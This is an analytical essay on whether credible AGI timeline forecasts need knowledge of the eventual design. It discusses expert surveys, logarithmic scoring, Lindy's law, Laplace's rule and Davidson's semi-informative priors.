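# Does predicting when AGI will arrive require knowing how it will be built?

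## What a timeline forecast claims and what it can rest on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, an AGI could keep a firm's accounts, check a proof and learn a new card game. A timeline forecast predicts when AGI will arrive, as a date, a range of dates or a probability for each year. Officials, investors and AI companies use these forecasts to plan. Forecasters do not know which design will achieve AGI, or whether any of today's designs will.

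### What counts as arrival

AGI forecasters are not all predicting the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. Language models wrote most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked their work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other writers mean a machine that could take over AI research, or one that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, plans for a system that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

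A machine that did superb legal work and could not install a tap might pass DeepMind's test but would fail the one that the research group AI Impacts uses in its surveys of AI researchers. The group asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 published researchers gave in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116.

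| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of full automation (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row covers the survey round presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The row's dates come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Newer surveys exist, including one from April and May 2026 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

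Grace and her co-authors call this gap surprising and say that they do not know its cause. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply ought already to be able to do every occupation. If anything, the dates should come in the opposite order. The definitions may not explain all 69 years, because the two questions differed in other ways. The survey told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations group had to think first about truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may well have pushed their dates back. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different people answered the two questions, so individual researchers did not contradict themselves.

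Even careful readers misunderstand what a forecast predicts. Sarma and colleagues say full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts told both groups of respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The form of the question matters too. Respondents who were asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. So a date like "2047" means fairly little unless one knows what the respondents had in mind and how they were asked.

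### Knowing the design and knowing the scores

The architecture of a learning system is its design, including how its parts connect and how it processes and stores information. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and on which most language models build, is an architecture. A paradigm is a family of architectures and training methods that share basic assumptions. Deep learning is a paradigm in which networks of simple units learn from examples through a very large number of small adjustments. The expert systems of the 1980s, whose programmers wrote the rules by hand, belonged to another. When Shah and colleagues write that they see no fundamental blocker to AI beyond human level under the "current paradigm", they mean something like large general-purpose models that learn by gradient descent, the usual method for making those adjustments. This describes the design only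 very coarsely and leaves out most of what an engineer would need to build such an AI.

Many measurements of AI performance come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A cognitive benchmark is designed to measure an ability such as reasoning, memory or learning.

Scaling laws are evidence partly about design and partly about performance. Researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of computation, measure each model's prediction error, and fit a curve. In a simple version, the part of the error that more computation can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−b), where C is the computation used in training and b is a constant that the researchers estimate. With an illustrative b of 0.05, ten times the computation leaves about 89% of the removable error, and another tenfold increase leaves about 89% of that. Sarma and colleagues count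 scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive signal. But the curve describes models of the design that the researchers tested. It also tracks only prediction error, so a forecaster still has to argue that a model with a given error could run a laboratory.

Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for progress in algorithms. If a developer trains this year's model with ten times last year's computation, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for any given result to a third, effective compute has risen thirtyfold. A forecaster can track this quantity without knowing what the better algorithms are, as long as somebody has measured how much computation they save.

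The demand for "detailed knowledge" of future AI therefore conflates knowing how a system is built with knowing what it can do, and a forecaster can have either without the other. The full description of the transformer was public in 2017, but it didn't show how well a much larger version would later score on a law exam. It is now common for a tester with paid access to a company's model to be able to score it on thousands of tasks while the company keeps the architecture secret.

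One well-known forecast used performance alone. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, with no information about how the programs worked, and extended the line. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recount in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the line passed the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him.

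It is less clear how far this carries over to AGI. The leading chess programs of those decades all looked ahead through possible moves, so forecasters never had to extrapolate across a change of paradigm. Chess also had a single rating that everybody accepted, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no metric of progress existed for HLMI.

### From "eventually" to a year

People who disagree about timelines are often making claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that AGI will come eventually. Someone may believe this because human brains are physical systems that already have general intelligence, and because people will probably keep trying to build other systems that have it. Another year without AGI doesn't refute this claim, and it is of little use for planning.

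A bound names a year, as in "AGI before 2100" or "no AGI before 2030". Shah and colleagues "find it plausible" that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They give no probability, so reaching the end of 2030 without it would not prove them wrong. They still use the claim to argue that safety measures should be ones that developers can quickly add to present systems. To call 2030 plausible, a forecaster needs to point to only one route that might be short enough, whereas ruling out AGI by 2030 requires showing that no route is short enough, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

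A probability distribution gives a chance of arrival by each year, so it covers every bound at once, but it can be very wide. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey, combined its questions about tasks and occupations, and arrived at a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He advises against quoting 2073 on its own, because the middle 60% of the probability covers 55 years. The surveyed researchers also disagreed widely, with the middle half giving automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance.

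The strongest claim a forecast can make is a narrow date, with most of the probability on one year or a handful of years. Such a forecast would be the most useful to a planner and is the easiest to prove wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected decades of AI predictions in a database, could check many of them because the forecasters had named years that have since passed.

### Scoring a wide forecast against a narrow one

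Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. Sharpness is how narrowly a forecast concentrates its probability. A forecaster can have either without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

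The logarithmic score covers both. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is a perfect score, and more negative scores are worse. For example, two forecasters might divide their probability for AGI's arrival among the twenty years from 2027 to 2046. Forecaster A gives 5% to each year. Forecaster B gives 80% to 2030 and about 1.05% to each of the other nineteen years.

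| | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If AGI arrives in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | ln 0.05 = −3.00 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 |
| Forecaster B | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | ln 0.0105 = −4.55 |

B beats A by 2.77 if the year is 2030 and loses by 1.56 if it is any other year in the window, so B scores higher on average as long as the real chance of 2030 is above about 36%. This means B can be overconfident and still beat A. If the real chance is 50%, B averages −2.39 and A stays at −3.00. A forecaster who gave 2030 a 50% chance and spread the rest as B does would average −2.17. In general, stating the real probabilities gives the best average logarithmic score.

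However, both A and B make a serious mistake by assigning zero probability to AGI arriving after 2046 or never arriving. If either happened, their logarithmic score would be minus infinity. A sensible forecaster always assigns some probability to outcomes outside the window.

Adamczewski gives a good reason for measuring the distance with a logarithm rather than in percentage points, though he was working on a related problem, fitting smooth curves to survey answers. One respondent had put a milestone at 90% likely within 150 years, and a curve fitted by squared differences in probability turned this into 99.98%. That is a change of about ten percentage points, but it cuts the chance that the milestone is still unmet from one in ten to one in five thousand. He recommends the log loss, which is built on the same logarithm, because it treats such a difference as large.

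This is hard to apply to AGI, which will arrive at most once. A single event gives a forecaster one score, which shows almost nothing about calibration. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main gaps. Anyone can instead score the same method on nearer or older questions, and then argue that its record carries over to AGI.

### Three theses

Some researchers think AGI is close but that an essential piece of it is still missing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years, and 52.4% said that it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% gave both answers. The percentages are not very reliable, because the sample is small and the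 definition is looser than HLMI, but they are enough to show that some researchers hold both views. This raises the question of whether those researchers are justified in giving their dates.

In this report, a probability is credible if there is good reason to expect the method behind it to be calibrated and to score better than spreading the probability evenly out of ignorance. Given this definition, there are three positions to test.

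Under the strict thesis, no probability for the date of AGI is credible without detailed knowledge of the candidate architectures and of how they score on cognitive tests. By that standard, B's narrow curve is not credible, and neither is Adamczewski's wide one unless the researchers behind it had that knowledge. Even one method that forecast comparable technologies well without either kind of knowledge would be strong evidence against the thesis.

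According to the precision thesis, forecasters need to know how AGI will be built only if their forecast is narrow. Someone without that knowledge can responsibly spread the probability over several decades, but can't responsibly put 80% on 2030. If this is right, forecasters who make narrow forecasts without the knowledge should be wrong much more often than their stated probabilities imply.

The optional thesis is that the knowledge helps but is never necessary, even for predicting a narrow date. The chess forecast partly supports this. Russell and Norvig did not need to know how the winning program would work to name the right year, but they did need thirty years of ratings. Each of these theses may well be true of knowledge about design but false of knowledge about measured performance, or the reverse.

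## The case that a credible date needs a known design

The strict thesis resembles an earlier argument in the philosophy of history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because that would mean knowing today what people will only find out tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either, at least where new knowledge shapes it.

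If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, then predicting when AGI will arrive means predicting when someone will have that idea, and only someone who already had the idea could foresee it.

### Predicting the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he just has. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept, since predicting it involves explaining what it is.

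But the forecaster could instead have predicted that a wheel, whatever it turns out to look like, will let two people move a load that now takes ten. He could have done so without inventing the wheel. Definitions of AGI work the same way. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, for example, specifies what the machines can do but not how they do it. MacIntyre might reply that this is no longer a prediction of the wheel, because a sledge or a tame ox would also fulfil it. That seems right, but it doesn't matter for a timeline forecast, which is equally correct whichever design fulfils it.

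The Stone Age forecaster's real problem is having no reason to say ten years rather than ten thousand. Popper's argument does not show that such reasons are impossible. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing any of the inventions, because the number changes fairly slowly. This is consistent with Popper's premise, since the office predicts only the number of new ideas, not their content.

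However, a patent office averages over many inventions, while AGI may depend on just one. Suppose ideas of the right size turn up at random, once every twenty years on average, and a forecaster knows this rate exactly. The forecaster's middle 50% range for the next idea still runs from about 6 to about 28 years from now. So Popper's and MacIntyre's point, when applied to dates, counts against narrow forecasts but not wide ones, which is roughly the precision thesis.

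The political scientist Henry Farrell goes further than Popper did. In *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, he denies that anyone can make even the limited, hedged predictions about AI that people make about well-understood phenomena. His view could draw some support from Sarma and colleagues, who think the disputes over AGI resemble what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. More data might then settle nothing until somebody finds a better way to frame the question.

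If so, this affects everyone's forecasts. Someone who holds that no probability for AGI by 2035 is justified cannot also call AGI by 2035 unlikely. Yet people often make this kind of argument because they want to say that AGI is far away.

### Steady work and new ideas

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes between people who expect AI to come from "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, and those who think it needs "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. People are reasonably good at predicting grind. Video games take plenty of creative work, and their release dates are often too optimistic but seldom ridiculous. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, may be the best example of predictable grind, because it averages the efforts of so many engineers.

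Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, even though they know exactly what they want to prove. If AGI needs an insight, nobody knows what it is about. Armstrong and Sotala therefore want much wider error bars on forecasts that depend on insight.

Armstrong and Sotala mainly criticize a type of forecast they call "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster picks some property of the brain, such as the number of operations it performs per second, and expects AI when computers match it. This assumes that building AI takes only sustained effort and no new insight. The forecast is valid only if the forecaster has justified that assumption, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often don't. They think somebody has justified it convincingly for only a few routes to AI, including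 whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. Forecasters also know the design for this route in advance, at least in outline, because engineers would be copying the brain.

They cite the physicist David Deutsch as an example of someone who expects an insight. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible, because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate anything a brain does. But he thought it needed a breakthrough in philosophy, because nobody understood how people create new explanations. He wanted a theory that would let us identify which programs can do this before anyone runs them. In his view, neither more hardware nor programs that behave more and more like people could replace that theory.

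Deutsch's version of the requirement is about as strict as possible, since he thinks that even recognising the right design depends on a theory nobody has. But he ended his essay by agreeing that we might be a single idea away from AGI, although it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. Somebody could have that idea next week, so his view doesn't support a late date.

How much an unknown insight should widen a forecast depends on how many different insights would each be enough. Armstrong and Sotala note that the problem would be milder if several insights could each lead to AI alone, but they want good grounds for assuming so. Suppose four ideas each take an average of twenty years to find. If any one of them is enough for AGI, and people look for all four at once, the first arrives after five years on average. If AGI needs all four, and each can be found only after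 the one before it, the average wait is eighty years. A forecaster who knows nothing about the design can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. I think the requirement view is most convincing here, because this ignorance can throw a forecast off by much more than a few years in either direction.

Work that once needed insight may also be becoming more like grind, because AI systems now do some of the searching. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that an AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. These famous mathematical problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks that AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, in which a very persistent system can pick up many ideas that people have missed.

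Experts had disagreed about when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance of doing so by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If the solution holds up, it came about fourteen years before that date. Armstrong and Sotala's work gives reason to expect such wide disagreement, and the early solution would show that unpredictable ideas can also come sooner than people think.

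Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes the case against Patel's view. In the mid-nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws for electricity and magnetism with a few equations. These implied that there were waves nobody had detected, which later became the basis for radio. An AI trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted every one of those measurements and never found radio. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar worry about AI itself, that present architectures may be unable to invent the ones that would lead to AGI.

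AGI may not need a breakthrough on the scale of Maxwell's, though. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, had been used in translation systems for about three years before the transformer appeared. Researchers who patiently try variations on known parts might well find another idea as big as the transformer. Nobody knows whether they would find a bigger one, and Smith also reports an estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

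### The missing ingredient

Deutsch wrote before large language models existed. Today's proponents of the requirement view start from those models and name something they lack. Sarma and colleagues call the dispute over these models arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They divide it into whether more computation and data will keep producing better models and whether those better models will ever amount to general intelligence.

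People who answer yes to both point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that the resulting models are each competent at coding, medicine and mathematics. They expect synthetic data, which models generate, to make up for shortages of human writing. Their opponents reply that developers will run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032, and that models still fail in odd ways on problems unlike those in their training data. The study of such failures that Sarma and colleagues cite is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

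Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that a system can use to plan its actions. He has proposed an architecture that would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting the next word. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, stresses continual learning. He thinks an intelligent system has to keep learning from the results of its own actions for as long as it runs, whereas a language model learns mostly from what people have written and is then frozen by its developers.

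In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build exercises that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The argument is a bit too quick, because a company that expected models to learn on the job in two years could still want to sell one that can use Excel this year.

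Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects AGI to come from a different paradigm. In *Foom and Doom 1* he argues that most of the work on such a system lies in getting it to be "relevant at all". If he is right, the successful design would score near zero for most of its development, and people forecasting from trends would be following the scores of other systems.

These arguments have the same structure. A trend in the performance of today's systems is evidence about those systems and similar ones. If AGI will be a different kind of system, even a very regular trend can't be used to predict when it will arrive. Some sceptics have been wrong about which tasks language models would master, but they could still be right about the limits of these trends.

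Beliefs about the design strongly affect the dates people give. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that present architectures are enough, give or take small improvements, with AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They associate the view that deep learning needs some targeted innovations with the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and the view that it will hit fundamental limits with the 2050s or later. They suggest looking at how models perform once a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Success on truly new problems would support the first view, and continued brittleness would support the last. But they say that designing a test to separate real generalisation from clever interpolation is an unsolved problem.

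Still, few of the people who name a missing ingredient refuse to give dates. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Patel has since revised his timeline, as have several others, after the research organisation METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Another was the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, and expects it to be good at learning from experience in the real world. News about the speed of progress prompted these revisions, although nobody had published the design of an AGI.

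### How long a missing idea takes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, answered an older form of the requirement view, which is the often-made argument that AGI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo pointed out that in 1900 one could have said the same about birds. Nobody could build a machine with a bird's efficiency or its ability to repair itself, but flight required neither. Once engines produced enough power for their weight, inventors worked out the rest within a few years, largely by trial and error. He suggested that computing power might play the role in AI that engines played in flight.

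The analogy with flight shows that engineers can match a natural ability without understanding how nature does it, but it is less clear that anyone could have used it to predict that powered flight would arrive in 1903. George Cayley had sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, so the broad design was available for a century while people waited for a light enough engine. The Wright brothers also had to work out how to steer. A forecaster in 1900 would have needed to know that the remaining problems were small, and people dispute whether the remaining problems are small for AGI.

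The blogger Scott Alexander responds to the missing-ingredient argument more directly in *New Paradigms Won’t Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, but denies that this means AGI is far away. He thinks the timing depends on how different the new paradigm has to be. LeCun, as Alexander reads him, thinks the first AGI might still use deep learning, so the missing idea might be about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old. If the missing idea has to be more fundamental, the last comparable one might be modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

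He then applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. One way to derive it is to assume that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one big idea and the next. If T years have passed since the last big idea, the chance that the next one comes within t more years is t/(T + t). That chance is 50% when t equals T, and 25% when t is a third of T. For the transformer, this gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years.

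| Size of the missing idea | Date of the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 2017 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning. The rest of the table follows from the same formula, using his date for the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers.

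His figures are enough to refute the claim that needing a new paradigm puts AGI safely beyond the 2030s. But the formula that gives a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer by 2029 also gives a 25% chance of none before 2053. The choice of row also matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives today's approach a 10% chance of being enough for AGI, and an 80% chance of getting there by 2035 if it is enough. Suppose also that AGI follows quickly once someone has the missing idea. If that idea is the size of the transformer, the overall chance of AGI by 2035 is 53%. If it is the size of the multi-layer perceptron, the chance is 20%. Forecasters can do this calculation without knowing the design, but knowing more about it would help them choose the row.

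Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI will soon be helping them. He also thinks a new idea would reach full strength quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

Alexander's boldest claim is that extrapolating from language models may work even if they never become AGI. He argues that companies have no reason to risk trying other approaches while scaling works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress resumes from where it stopped. Armstrong and Sotala test trends that nobody can fully explain by asking whether they would have survived if history had gone a little differently. They judge that Moore's law would have, as long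 as there was a market economy and no great catastrophe. Alexander is in effect claiming that AI progress would survive the failure of its leading design.

Alexander's own list of landmarks gives some reason for doubt, since 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Perhaps that gap was so long because researchers had little money and slow computers, in which case it is a poor guide to the next one, but there are few cases to check that explanation against. His own forecast is suitably wide. In *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for the later dates partly because of trouble with continual learning.

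A new paradigm could also make AGI arrive sooner. A forecast that considers only language models leaves out other routes, each of which can only raise the chance of AGI by a given year. If language models have a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2035 and another approach has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. In a comment on *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader gives a reason to take other approaches seriously. By the reader's estimate, a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. Small groups could then afford to try many unusual designs at that scale, and a new design might build on language models even if they are not enough by themselves. The commenter doesn't think such reasons alone justify putting the chance of AGI in the next ten years above about 25%.

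### Inventors who misjudged their own inventions

Even the people closest to an invention have failed to see it coming, which suggests that knowing the design is not enough for a good forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also rejects dates based on computing power, gives examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, three years before he ran the first chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that it was impossible.

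Wright himself told the story, in a speech in Paris in 1908, and added that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. The fifty-year figure is doubtful, because by then it made a good story and a biography of the brothers has him saying a thousand years instead. But his pessimism was probably real, since he had just spent a discouraging summer with a glider that produced far less lift than he expected from the published tables.

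Fermi's case is weaker evidence. It rests on the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible at all, not when one would be achieved, and a single success doesn't show that he was badly calibrated. Yudkowsky adds that he believes Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years off, but says he has lost the source.

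Both examples are also hand-picked. Samuel Langley, backed by the US War Department, was confident enough to launch his aeroplane in December 1903, and it fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. Choosing inventors like Langley instead would make experts look too optimistic.

A defender of the strict thesis can reply that neither Wright in 1901 nor Fermi in early 1939 had the finished design. This is true, but the requirement is then very hard to meet in time to be useful, because Wright had the finished design only about when he had the aeroplane. In each case, a measurement changed the outlook. In the autumn of 1901 the Wrights built a small wind tunnel, tested dozens of wing shapes and found that the published tables had misled them. In March 1939 Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia University found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases about two neutrons. This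 made a chain reaction plausible more than three years before anyone had a working reactor.

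## Forecasting from base rates alone

Wilbur Wright and Fermi were too pessimistic about their own work, but psychologists have more often found that people are too optimistic about theirs. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe a team in Israel, which included Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. About a year in, everyone wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, although his own estimate had been as short as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

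EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* uses the curriculum example to explain two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the inside view start from the details of the project and the people working on it, while those who take the outside view start from a reference class, the set of similar past cases. They then look for the base rate, which is how often or how quickly those cases succeeded.

Psychologists call the team's mistake the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in 1994 by asking 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

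So detailed knowledge can make a forecast worse if it distracts people from the record of similar projects, which counts against the strict thesis. But the curriculum expert had such a record to consult. Nobody has finished an AGI project, so a forecaster has to estimate a base rate for AGI from failed attempts.

### Counting the years without AGI

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem, estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

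Tom Davidson applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He started the count in 1956, when the field of AI began at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But it also implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Counting months instead of years raises the chance for those ten years to 99%.

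Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. He calls this the first-trial probability, p. In his preferred version, the forecaster pretends to have already seen one success and 1/p − 1 failures. After n real years of failure there is still one success, now among 1/p + n observations, so the chance of success next year is 1/(1/p + n). The chance of another failure is (1/p − 1 + n)/(1/p + n). Multiplying m of these fractions, each with one more failed year than the last, gives the chance of m further failures. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, and subtracting the result from one leaves a simple rule:

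chance of AGI within m years = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

By 2026 there have been 70 failed years since Dartmouth.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years, from 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, from 2026 | Years from 2026 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% | 71 |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1,069 |

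Seventy years of failure have cut Laplace's figure to about an eighth and hardly changed the one in the bottom row. Davidson thinks these decades of failure are weak evidence for the common view that AGI must be far off. In his model, anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the start that it would take centuries.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

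Davidson estimates p from four reference classes. He gives most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out the fields that failed, he lowers his estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to p = 1/300. He also considers inventions that transformed work and society. Assuming there have been two, he gets an upper limit of 1/130 for p.

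Davidson uses another class, transformative technologies, to rule out implausibly high values of p. If scientists are now trying to build ten such technologies, and each has a p well above 1/100, the method predicts more of these inventions per decade than he finds believable. The last class is famous mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

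Davidson considers the conjectures the least relevant, although they have the best data. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak. He chooses a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and accepts that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

A calendar year is also a crude unit, because a year in which a few dozen people work on AI counts as much as one in which tens of thousands do. Davidson therefore does a second calculation that treats each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He uses percentages because he doesn't know how much work AGI needs, even to within an order of magnitude. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the number of researchers in the United States, so trials were accumulating much faster in AI than in a typical field. This raises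 his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

In a third count, each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run is a trial, and the estimate rises to 15%. He cautiously assumed that the most expensive run would cost $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

Davidson gives each count 30% of the initial weight and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduces the weight of any version that predicted AGI before 2020. He estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Cautious inputs give 1% and 5% for those years, and aggressive inputs give 18% and 35%.

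One obvious objection is that the chance of building AGI has not been the same every year, since nobody could have built it in 1957. Davidson tried versions in which AGI needs several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. For p = 1/300, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%, because these versions move probability from the early years to later ones.

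Forecasters who use base rates alone assume that nobody knows how many achievements are missing. If a forecaster knows that two independent pieces are missing after 64 years of attempts at each, the 20% estimate from Laplace's rule falls to 4%, and with three missing it falls to 0.8%. LeCun and Sutton claim to have this kind of knowledge when they name an ingredient that language models lack. If they are right, that knowledge could matter more than anything in the base rate. But the calculation also requires that progress on one piece tells us nothing about the others, which seems unlikely.

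### Waiting for the plane to taxi

Davidson's rule gives AGI some chance of arriving next year, however far away it looks. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had avoided this problem by instead forecasting when researchers will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New Paper*, quotes their metaphor of predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off.

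Fallenstein and Mennen argue that this wait follows a Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail than a bell curve. They argue this partly from dimensional analysis. If the time already spent is the only length of time a forecaster knows, the forecast can depend only on the ratio between the future wait and the past one. They also appeal to stable distributions, the shapes that sums of many random quantities tend towards, most of which have Pareto-like tails.

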